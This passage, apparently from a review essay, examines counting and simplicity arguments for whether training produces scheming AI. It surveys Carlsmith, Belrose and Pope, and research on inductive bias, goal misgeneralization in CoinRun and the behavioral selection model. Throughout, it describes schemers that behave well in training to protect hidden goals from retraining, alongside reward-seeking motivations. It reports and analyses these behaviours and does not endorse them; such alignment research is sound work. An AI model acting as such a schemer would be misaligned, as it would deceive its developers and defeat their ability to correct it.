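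The premise has some support from games. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their Sokoban network generates routes and selects between them, but Sokoban is close to the mazes that Vendrov named as an exception. The evidence from chess counts more against his view. In 2022 he expected that the network in AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, would not search without the conventional search program attached to it, though he was less sure about this than about other systems. Researchers have since found look-ahead in the similar network of Leela Chess Zero, although they haven't shown that it compares plans in the way Vendrov's definition requires. Sandmann and colleagues found cautious habits overriding this look-ahead, which fits a suggestion from one of Vendrov's commenters that networks will learn a mixture of search and rules of thumb.

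These results don't show that the networks learned to search because search is compact. A network that trains on many different Sokoban levels needs a method that works on new ones, whether or not the method is short. The compression argument also predicts, more surprisingly, that search can appear even after training on a single maze, and the game experiments didn't test that.

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can take many more steps than a single pass through the network allows, and can refer back to what it has written. Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the ability to store and reuse intermediate results would favour mesa-optimization by relaxing the limit on running time. They also suggested that a system that learns to predict people may have to represent how people pursue goals, and could reuse that machinery to pursue goals of its own.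 Vendrov's objection assumed a fixed budget of 50 steps, so it is weaker for models that reason at length.

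## Counting arguments for scheming

A network that plans may behave well in training because it has the goals its developers intended. It may instead be scheming, which means behaving well to protect a different goal because it predicts that developers would otherwise retrain it and change that goal.

A schemer and a non-schemer can behave the same way in training, so some people estimate how likely training is to produce a schemer from the number of possible schemers. Carlsmith examined this reasoning in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He thinks some version of it underlies most arguments for expecting scheming, or at least the ones he finds most compelling.

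### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Training scores a model on limited stretches of activity, which researchers call *episodes*. An episode might be one programming task. The schemers in Carlsmith's report care about something beyond the end of the episode. His *strict counting argument* has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode.
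3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect gradient descent to select a schemer.

Suppose the task is to write a program. A model that only wants to draw maps during the episode will draw maps and earn little reward, but a model that wants the world to be full of maps in a hundred years can write the program now and wait. This kind of scheming is a good strategy only if behaving well can keep training from changing the model's goal, and if the model might later get a chance to act on that goal.

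The first step doesn't imply that every non-schemer is safe. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level had the wrong goal, but it wasn't pretending to have another one.

Carlsmith explains the strict argument without endorsing it, because the fourth step needs a further claim about which networks training tends to produce. He gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, if scheming is a good strategy.
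2. Without some additional reason to think that training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Someone who thinks the chance of scheming is 10% could accept the hazy version, because it doesn't require believing that schemers outnumber other models or that scheming is more likely than not. Carlsmith admits that the argument is "not especially principled".

### The overfitting parallel

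The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attack both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They construct an argument of the same form about *overfitting*, which happens when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones:

1. A network needs to implement a fairly specific function to generalize beyond its training data.
2. An overfitted network can do almost anything on new data.
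3. In this sense, there are more overfitted networks than networks that generalize.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect gradient descent to select an overfitted network.

Before deep learning, many researchers expected models with more parameters than data points to overfit. A popular textbook from 2006 illustrated overfitting with curves that pass through every data point but swing wildly between them.

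Belrose and Pope test the argument on an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums to each pair, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of them answer all 992 training problems correctly and differ only on the other pairs.

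Almost all of those functions are useless. One chosen at random has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right about any new pair. The share that gets more than half of the new pairs right was too small for the software Belrose and Pope tried, but a rough calculation puts it below 10<sup>−184,000,000</sup>. If training were equally likely to find any function that fits the data, no network would learn to add. But networks do generalize to new problems, even though training can also produce useless functions. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else.

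The hazy argument has a parallel in overfitting too. There seem to be many ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, but we now have a lot of evidence that networks usually don't overfit.

One reader objected that this evidence came only after researchers had put a lot of effort into finding methods that avoid overfitting, so it doesn't show that it was wrong to expect the problem beforehand. Nobody has yet found and tested the equivalent methods for scheming. The objection helps the hazy argument, which is about what to think before we know how training behaves, but it can't justify the fourth step of the strict argument.

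### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice only because people make them to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every orientation of a die in space, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. It would also give every event a probability of 50% if we applied it to "it happens" and "it doesn't happen".

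A forum post from May 2026 makes the same criticism using Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random straight line drawn across a circle from edge to edge is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle with its corners touching it.

- If we choose both ends of the line at random on the circle, it is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the opposite third of the circle.
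- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, it is 1/2. The point has to be in the inner half of the radius.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. The midpoint has to be inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats a set of possibilities equally, but the question doesn't specify which set to use. The post compares a count of goals to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. A future AI system will be very complicated, and describing it only by its goal may similarly distort how common different kinds of system are.

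Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid in general. Carlsmith replied that they need to offer an alternative. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems right to give each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer. Rejecting the principle altogether leaves that judgment unexplained. But a town divides naturally into people, and nobody has shown that there is a similarly natural way to divide up an AI system's possible goals.

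### Are goals separate from behaviour?

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a restricted version of the principle of indifference. If one variable explains another, he would apply the principle only to the explanatory variable. If an AI system's goal explains its behaviour, we could then give equal weight to possible goals without giving equal weight to possible behaviours. This could preserve the strict counting argument while ruling out the one about overfitting.

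Belrose and Pope therefore also deny that goals explain behaviour in the way the argument requires. They reject what they call *goal realism*, the view that a system has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a word people use to summarize the resulting behaviour.

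One of their reasons is that a system that could pursue any goal in the slot would need to store information that is useless for its current goal, and couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. The Sokoban agent from an earlier section is consistent with this argument, since its preference for short routes came from the timing of its search and wasn't stored as a goal.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit objective may not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate *N* plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If *N* is enormous, the program might pick a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, because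 it learned its estimates from records of past operations, and nothing in those records would make the estimate for blackmail especially low.

Their last example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because a frog with either aim would catch the same number of flies. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at. Evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, which is easier than giving it a precise aim, and they think the same is true of gradient descent.

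This is less reassuring if the situations change. A frog surrounded by drifting specks of soot may starve, whatever we decide about its aims. One reader similarly pointed out that evolution shaped people to have children, yet South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

Carlsmith thinks that explicit goals can straightforwardly explain behaviour. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and has worked out that the flight will get him there. Belrose and Pope later clarified that they didn't mean to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. They aimed their attack on goal realism at readers who still accept some form of indifference. The strict argument requires more than ordinary goals like the one in Carlsmith's example, because training must be able to exchange one goal for another while leaving the rest of the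 system unchanged.

### What should we count?

Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions leads to the absurd prediction about overfitting, and concluded that we should count programs instead. Far more programs then implement a simple function than a complex one, because a short program leaves more bits free to vary, as in Wentworth's argument about compact solutions.

In the addition example, suppose training picks a long string of bits at random from all the strings that answer the 992 training problems correctly, and the network runs the string as a program. Recording one of 19,999 possible sums takes about 14.3 bits, so a program that memorizes the training answers has to fix at least about 14,200 bits. The remaining bits can encode any answers for the other pairs. If a program that really adds takes 1,000 bits, the rest of the string is free, so there are about 2<sup>13,200</sup> times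 as many strings that add as strings that memorize.

By this count, the network should learn to add once it has seen more than about 70 problems, because storing 70 answers takes as much space as the addition program. Counting functions instead predicts that it won't learn to add until it has seen nearly all of the 100 million problems.

The same calculation rebuts a second parody by Belrose and Pope. They suggest that overfitting might count as simple, because an overfitted network could give the same answer to every new problem. But that network would still have to store the 14,200 bits of training answers.

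Hubinger's reply therefore removes the strongest reason to reject every counting argument, but it doesn't provide a count of schemers. In a 2022 talk, he had compared three kinds of well-behaved model to religious figures. A "Christ" simply has the right goals, and he said there is essentially only one. A "Martin Luther" follows a description of the right goals, as Luther followed the Bible, and there are several because a model can find the description in different ways. A "Blaise Pascal" behaves well because it expects to benefit, like someone who accepts Pascal's wager.

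Alex Turner objected that this can't be a count of parameter settings. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so even the "Christ" model has millions of parameter settings. Hubinger said he was explaining the idea at a very high level, and accepted that nobody understands the space of parameter settings well enough to count them effectively.

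Belrose objected that programs are no better, because they vary in length while a network's size is fixed. Hubinger answered that the mathematics can easily be adapted to programs of fixed size, as in the addition example. But the adapted version still assumes that a network's parameters behave like the bits of a program. Belrose would accept a calculation that used the actual distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters, but she wouldn't call it a counting argument, since it wouldn't rely on indifference.

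### Counting and simplicity as the same argument

Carlsmith notes that people sometimes present the strict argument as one about simplicity. In this version, gradient descent favours simple models, and schemers can be simple because almost any goal can lead to scheming. He finds that such discussions are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how gradient descent is supposed to select for it.

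The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of one argument. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, he imagines a program that contains the words "The goal is" followed by a space for the goal. If nobody specifies the rest, whatever bits happen to be in the space become the goal. One can describe this in terms of counting, since the list "The goal is aardvark", "The goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than the list containing only "The goal is helpfulness", or in terms of simplicity, since "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness".

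To see why these are equivalent, suppose we choose each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin. The chance that its first *k* bits spell out a particular instruction is 2<sup>−k</sup>. If the space for the goal holds 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 ways to fill it, and each is 1,048,576 times less likely than the unfinished instruction "The goal is". The number of goals exactly offsets the lower probability of each longer description, so all the goals together are as likely as the unfinished instruction.

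In practice we want to compare one intended goal with a particular set of unintended ones, and then the terms needn't cancel. Suppose 1,000 unintended goals would each lead a model to scheme, and each takes 20 bits to describe. Their combined weight is 1,000 × 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about 0.00095. The intended goal outweighs them if its description takes 8 bits (2<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.0039), but not if it takes 12 (2<sup>−12</sup>, or about 0.00024).

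| Weighting | 1,000 unintended goals | Intended goal | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal counts equally | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2<sup>−k</sup>, intended goal takes 8 bits | 0.00095 | 0.0039 | 80% |
| 2<sup>−k</sup>, intended goal takes 12 bits | 0.00095 | 0.00024 | 20% |
| As above, but scheming takes 3 extra bits | 0.00012 | 0.00024 | 67% |

Four bits reverse the result. The last row includes the extra machinery a schemer needs for tasks such as working out when to behave well, and three bits of it are enough to reverse the result again. Carlsmith considers simplicity arguments weak partly because he expects the extra thinking to matter more than the simpler goal.

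### What does counting add?

In a review of the post on the forum, Zack Davis asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will almost certainly lose, but this reasoning works only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its chance of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance is close to 60%.

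In the example above, the answer to Davis's question is about 10 bits. A thousand equally long goals together weigh about as much as one goal whose description is 10 bits shorter, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The number of unintended goals is relevant, but doubling it has the same effect as making the intended goal's description one bit longer. Nobody knows the relevant lengths to anything like that precision. Belrose and Pope also warn that if "simple" just means "short in a language that gives likely things short names", calling schemers simple is only another way of calling them likely.

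Another participant replied to Davis that counting still works if we weight each goal by its relative probability. In his view, every reasonable measure we can define puts most of the weight on goals that differ from what people want. Davis answered that a similar argument would predict that image classifiers and helpful assistants can't work. He pointed out that researchers fixed the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels. An astronomical number of strange goals also fitted those levels, but the agent learned to fetch the coin.

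Byrnes has a good reply to this example. The CoinRun agent couldn't scheme, so the extra levels exposed its wrong goal. A schemer would fetch the coin in every level, whatever it wanted, because doing so would help it avoid correction. More training examples rule out more functions, but they don't rule out any goal that would lead a capable model to give the right answers.

Byrnes accepts that scheming takes long-term planning that most possible networks lack, so counting is evidence against a network having this ability. But people who worry about powerful AI already assume that training has produced it. He also concedes that deception takes extra computation, since the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts against scheming, though perhaps only very slightly. He agrees that counting goals provides negligible evidence of doom if we have other reasons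 to think that models won't scheme. After reading his comment, Davis lowered his rating of Belrose and Pope's post from +9 to +1.

### What overfitting tells us about schemers

Carlsmith defends the hazy argument with a story about Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If this is all we know, it seems reasonable to give a high probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant, and weighting every restaurant equally would make it 91%. We then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting venues would have led us to expect the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our minds much about where Bob ate.

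It would be different if we had seen Bob search for Mexican food in another town full of Chinese restaurants, because that would be evidence about his taste. Similarly, networks' failure to overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever steers training away from overfitting also steers it away from schemers. Carlsmith asks what this could be. It might be a bias towards models that behave similarly on old and new data, but a schemer pursues the same goal on both. It might also be a bias towards simplicity, but that could favour schemers.

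The story makes the hazy argument look more orderly than it is, because restaurants are much easier to count than "ways to become a schemer". But Carlsmith is right that good results on new data don't distinguish a schemer from an honest model. This also undermines Belrose and Pope's closing estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting indifference removes a reason for a high probability, but justifying a low one requires evidence that training disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly list some, including networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

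Carlsmith adds that they left out two arguments for scheming that depend on the order in which a model learns things. In one, a model picks up an unintended goal that works well enough in training, and only later becomes able to see that scheming would protect that goal. Counting and simplicity arguments don't depend on this order, so refuting them doesn't refute this argument.

### Would any reasonable measure give the same answer?

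A commenter under the May 2026 post tried to avoid choosing a measure. He argued that almost every way of spreading probability over possible minds gives a tiny share to those that value human happiness, unless we deliberately build in that preference. He asked readers to imagine a transformer with a quadrillion layers and every possible setting of its parameters. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and he expected a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly.

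The post's author called the first argument a counting argument about counting arguments. He or she found the imaginary transformer a more reasonable starting point, but answered it with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, since most would grow into blobs of brain. Yet evolution has repeatedly produced legs because they are useful in the environments where intelligent animals evolved. To know whether training would produce friendliness in the same way, we need to know what it selects for.

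The commenter also doubted that anyone can avoid assigning a probability. Suppose a bet pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't, and the outcome can't affect the person betting. Almost anyone would accept, which implies that they put the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion. The author conceded that counting should provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the more the count differs from how developers train AI systems.

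### What the argument needs besides a count

Nearly all of the commenter's final estimate that a superintelligent network would be friendly comes from his beliefs about training rather than from the count. He guessed, purely for illustration, that a random superintelligent network has almost no chance of being friendly, that starting from a network trained on human text raises the chance to about 20%, and that further training raises it to about 50%.

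To predict anything, the strict argument would have to start from a measure that reflects how training works. That measure would have to predict that networks learn to add, and then assign weights to schemers and other models without further adjustment. Description length passes the first test in the example above, but the weights it assigns depend on the description language. A network that has learned from human text may already represent helpfulness, so a few more bits could be enough to make helpfulness its goal. But the same network will represent many other things that could become goals with as few extra bits, including some that are simpler than helpfulness.

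The argument also works only if scheming would help a model achieve most of the goals being counted. A model has no reason to wait if it can fully achieve its goal within an episode, and good behaviour won't protect a goal that training would change anyway. The count must exclude both kinds of goal. It must also include a penalty for the extra reasoning a schemer needs to connect a distant goal to today's programming task, since an honest model can skip that reasoning.

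Formalization weakened the strict argument, because weighting all functions equally leads to a prediction about overfitting that experiments contradict, and nobody has justified weighting all goals equally. It shifted the debate over the hazy argument to the inductive bias of gradient descent. Carlsmith says evidence about that bias could quickly outweigh whatever the count suggests, and that he would then be happy to give counting arguments less attention.

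## Which solutions neural network training favours

Arguments about the goals of trained systems need a weighting over the networks that training could produce. Researchers have measured such a weighting for the functions that networks compute. Developers draw a network's starting parameters at random, usually from a normal distribution. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and a function's share of parameter space is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute it.

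Suppose a tiny network has one input *x*, which is 0 or 1, and two parameters, *w* and *b*. It outputs 1 if *wx* + *b* is positive and 0 otherwise. If *w* and *b* are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0, the network has a 37.5% chance of always outputting 0 and the same chance of always outputting 1. It has a 12.5% chance of copying its input and a 12.5% chance of reversing it. Constant outputs are more common, even though nobody built in a preference for them, because the other two functions require *w* to have the opposite sign to *b* and a larger absolute value.

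*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that large neural networks are biased towards simple functions, and that this is why they do well on new data.

### Measuring the preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this bias for functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function assigns one bit to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. They chose the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times, recorded which function it computed each time, and estimated each function's complexity *K* with a compression algorithm.

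The probability that the network computed a given function fell roughly exponentially as the function's complexity *K* rose. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as about 2<sup>K</sup>, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and the total probability was about the same for complex functions as for simple ones. Steven Byrnes described the same cancellation for goals, but here it was measured in a real network.

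Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by making the starting parameters vary eight times as widely. The simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function, but this no longer offset the much larger number of complex ones. They trained both versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random from the 2<sup>64</sup> functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Because the experiment changed the strength of the bias directly, it is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success.

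### Does gradient descent follow these shares?

Gradient descent could still favour different functions from those a random draw favours. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* with networks that learn to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and uses a few training examples at a time.

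The researchers trained a network a million times from different starting parameters, each time on the same 10,000 images. Each trained network then labelled the same 100 new images, and the researchers counted how often each of the 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible patterns of labels appeared. They also estimated how often each pattern would appear among randomly chosen networks that fit the training images. Such networks are too rare to find by trial and error, so they used a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

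The same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For the most common patterns, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks mislabelled 1.9% of the new images on average and the random ones 1.6%, although only about one possible pattern in 10<sup>25</sup> has three mistakes or fewer. Similar comparisons with clothing images and film reviews also showed strong correlations.

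Wentworth's argument about compact solutions needed this kind of evidence, because it assumed that training finds working parameter settings about equally often. But a factor of ten is about 3.3 bits, and three or four bits were enough to reverse the answer in the previous section's comparison of goals. Agreement that is impressive on a scale of 10<sup>30</sup> can therefore be too rough to decide between an honest model and a schemer.

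### Solutions that training could have found

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, deliberately looked for solutions that fit the training data but do poorly on new data. They trained one network normally to recognize house numbers in photographs, and a second, "poisoned" network to label the same training images correctly but give wrong answers on an extra set of images. Both networks got every training image right, but on new images the normal network was right 97.1% of the time and the poisoned one 28.2%.

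To compare how much parameter space surrounds each solution, they moved the parameters away from it in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance at which the training error passed a fixed limit. In a space with many dimensions, small differences in distance produce enormous differences in volume. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a region 9% wider in every direction has about 10<sup>10,000</sup> times the volume. For the house numbers, the regions around good solutions had at least that many times the volume of those around bad ones.

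Huang and colleagues also found a simple solution that training can miss. They trained a network to separate two groups of points with a circular gap between them. When the gap was wide, the network found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, the circle still separated the groups perfectly, but it passed so close to the points that a slight change in the parameters would misclassify some of them. The network instead drew an irregular boundary around individual points. A solution that is easy for a person to describe may therefore occupy only a small share of parameter space.

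Measuring a region's volume by sampling random directions can produce an estimate that is far too small, because the region may be very long in a few directions that the sample almost always misses. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduced this problem by sampling the flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They also redefined the region as the nearby networks whose outputs stay almost the same, and its size as the probability that randomly chosen starting parameters would land in it.

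The estimate of this probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model, was one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>, or about 1.2 billion bits of description length. Any particular trained network is extremely improbable, so the number means little by itself, but comparisons between networks can be informative. A poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million parameters had a smaller region than a normal one. The regions also tended to shrink during training, as the networks learned more.

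In the dispute over counting arguments, Nora Belrose had said she would accept a calculation based on the distribution from which developers draw starting parameters. These estimates use that distribution, but each covers only the region around one network's parameters. Many other parameter settings can produce the same function, for example those that put the network's units in a different order. Scherlis and Belrose warn that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They think training probably doesn't sample solutions exactly in proportion to volume, but they find weaker versions of the idea reasonable.

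### Large regions can contain bad solutions

Neural networks don't learn well from very little data, as they would if volume always favoured good solutions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) investigated why in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained some networks on a small part of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits and others on much more of it. The networks trained on more images also fit the small set, and they recognized new digits much better. But among solutions that fit the small set, their solutions occupied far less volume than the poor ones produced by training on the small set alone.

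More data shrank nearly all the regions, but it shrank those around the poor solutions faster. The regions around the good solutions then became large by comparison, and training could find those solutions. In an arithmetic task and a task with points arranged in a spiral, though, training sometimes found solutions with smaller regions than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions with similar behaviour might together outweigh a few large ones.

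For arguments about AI goals, this means that training can measurably favour large regions without favouring what developers want. What it favours also depends on which alternatives the training data have ruled out.

### The local learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of models such as neural networks, describes the space around a solution in another way. Instead of estimating its volume, researchers ask how fast the volume shrinks as they allow less extra error. If V(c) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose error is within *c* of the solution's, then for small *c*

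V(c) ≈ constant × c<sup>λ</sup>

up to a slowly changing factor. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC.

For example, suppose a network has one parameter *w* and its error is *w*². The error stays below *c* as long as *w* is between −√*c* and √*c*. Making *c* a hundred times smaller makes this range ten times smaller, so λ is 1/2. If the error is *w*⁴, the same change makes the range only 3.2 times smaller, and λ is 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the error adds nothing to λ. If all *N* parameters affect the error as in the first case, λ is *N*/2. A higher λ means the data determine the parameters more tightly, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a solution with a higher λ as more complex.

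If two solutions have the same error but λ is 100 for one and 102 for the other, the first has 10,000 times the volume of the second at *c* = 0.01, assuming equal constants. *Patterning* (2026) explains that λ determines which of two equally accurate algorithms Bayesian learning favours. This does not establish that gradient descent favours the same one, so the experiments by Mingard and colleagues are also relevant here.

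The LLC also avoids a problem with measuring width. In many networks, doubling the parameters of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the function unchanged but can make the region look wider or narrower. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that smooth changes of coordinates like this one don't alter λ.

To estimate λ, researchers let the parameters wander randomly near the solution, with a pull that keeps them close. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which applies the method to transformers, gives the formula

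estimated λ = nβ × (average error while wandering − error at the solution)

where *n* is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the error limits the wandering.

According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), studies published in 2026 applied the method and related ones to much larger language models. One used Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and another used a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores answers during training. The paper also notes that earlier work at this scale had no independently identified mechanism to compare the results with, had no standard for how far the parameters should move, and hadn't separated the LLC from a simpler measure of how much each parameter matters. Even a perfect estimate would give the complexity of a solution without revealing what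 the solution does, so two models with the same λ could have different goals.

### What the CoinRun agent learned

The CoinRun experiment comes closer to measuring goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so its skills carried over although the intended goal didn't.

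The correction that Zack Davis cited was to place the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. This greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing more levels helped further. A later replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level. The agent learned to find coins throughout the level, although it had never seen one in the first four fifths during training.

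The agent learned the general rule of fetching coins anywhere, although fetching them only near the end would also have fit this training. But the wrong rule that the first agent followed was also simple.

In other tests, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around that corner. A little variety in the cheese's position wasn't enough to stop the agent using location as a guide; the area had to be quite large. They trained another agent to go to a yellow diagonal line. When they offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so its preference for colour came from the network's inductive bias.

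Even the CoinRun agent's wrong goal was hard to identify. One part of the network, the *critic*, predicts future reward, and another, the *actor*, chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall. One training run with one reward had given the critic and the actor different substitutes for the coin. Anyone assigning a probability to each possible goal would first have to decide which of these was the agent's goal.

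### From functions to motives

The volume measurements don't assign probabilities to motives. In the digit experiment, a function was a pattern of labels on new images from the same source as the training images. A schemer behaves well on familiar tasks, so a comparable test on those tasks would count a schemer and an honest model as the same function. Scherlis and Belrose's region around a language model could also include networks with different motives, as long as their outputs on the test text were nearly the same. To tell a schemer from an honest model, the test would have to include situations in which a schemer would behave differently.

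Poisoned networks are also a poor substitute for schemers, because they have to fit many unrelated wrong answers, which takes a lot of information. A schemer's bad behaviour could all follow from one goal that is short to describe, so its region of parameter space need not be much smaller than an honest model's.

Scherlis and Belrose nevertheless hope that volume estimates could one day help detect scheming. Their estimates could distinguish the poisoned classifier from the normal one using only training images on which the two behaved alike. If scheming requires extra machinery, it might also be detectable on ordinary tasks. But people would need to know how large a region of parameter space an equally capable honest model should occupy, and a difference in capability could easily hide the effect.

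Another gap is that the shares of parameter space describe networks with random parameters, but developers of language models usually begin reinforcement learning with a network already trained on a large amount of text.

### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a way to reason about motives without first measuring parameter space. They consider how much each possible motivation causes training to favour it, and how likely the motivation was before that selection, which they call an "implicit prior".

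Their example is a model that earns reward by passing software tests and getting a good score from a reward model. They draw a diagram of what causes what, from the model's actions to its reward and then to its influence after developers deploy it. Three kinds of motivation could do as well as possible in this simplified process:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected by training.
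- A *schemer* wants something that being selected would help it achieve later, such as more paperclips.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward.

A model with the motivation its developers intended scores lower if the reward is flawed. For example, a model motivated only to write correct code loses points when a faulty test rejects correct code.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference. Suppose, for example, that after a model learns from text, the intended motivation is 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, which is ten times as likely as scheming. Suppose also that flawed tests cause each stage of training to halve the weight of the intended motivation relative to the other two. After ten stages, the intended motivation and reward-seeking are about equally likely, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. But reward-seeking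 is still ten times as likely as scheming, because both earned full reward and training therefore didn't change the ratio between them.

The counting arguments were meant to supply that ratio, and the model doesn't supply it either. Mallen and Shlegeris list considerations that favour different outcomes. The number of goals that would lead to scheming favours scheming, while a preference for fast computation would favour reward-seeking and might favour narrow habits even more. Learning from human text, or from a description of the intended behaviour, could favour what developers want.

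The original post on the behavioral selection model argues that training may not always select the best-scoring motivation. Current models often finish reinforcement learning without trying some cheats that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Developers also test models and change the training if they dislike the results, which can work against a motivation that earned high reward. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the original left out how a model's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

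Developers could distinguish some of the possible motivations by credibly offering a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker would accept, even if this led developers to retrain it before deployment. A model that wanted influence after deployment would refuse so that developers didn't discover its motive, but a model with the intended motivation might refuse too. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* makes the related criticism that most existing methods describe how models behave on familiar inputs and don't look for evidence that could distinguish one motive from another.

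Researchers could train many copies of a small language model and count how often each response appears, as Mingard and colleagues did with patterns of labels. That would measure how often training produces models that take the offer. To tell which refusals came from honest models and which from schemers, they would need another situation in which the two behave differently, or a way to find the reason for refusing inside the network.
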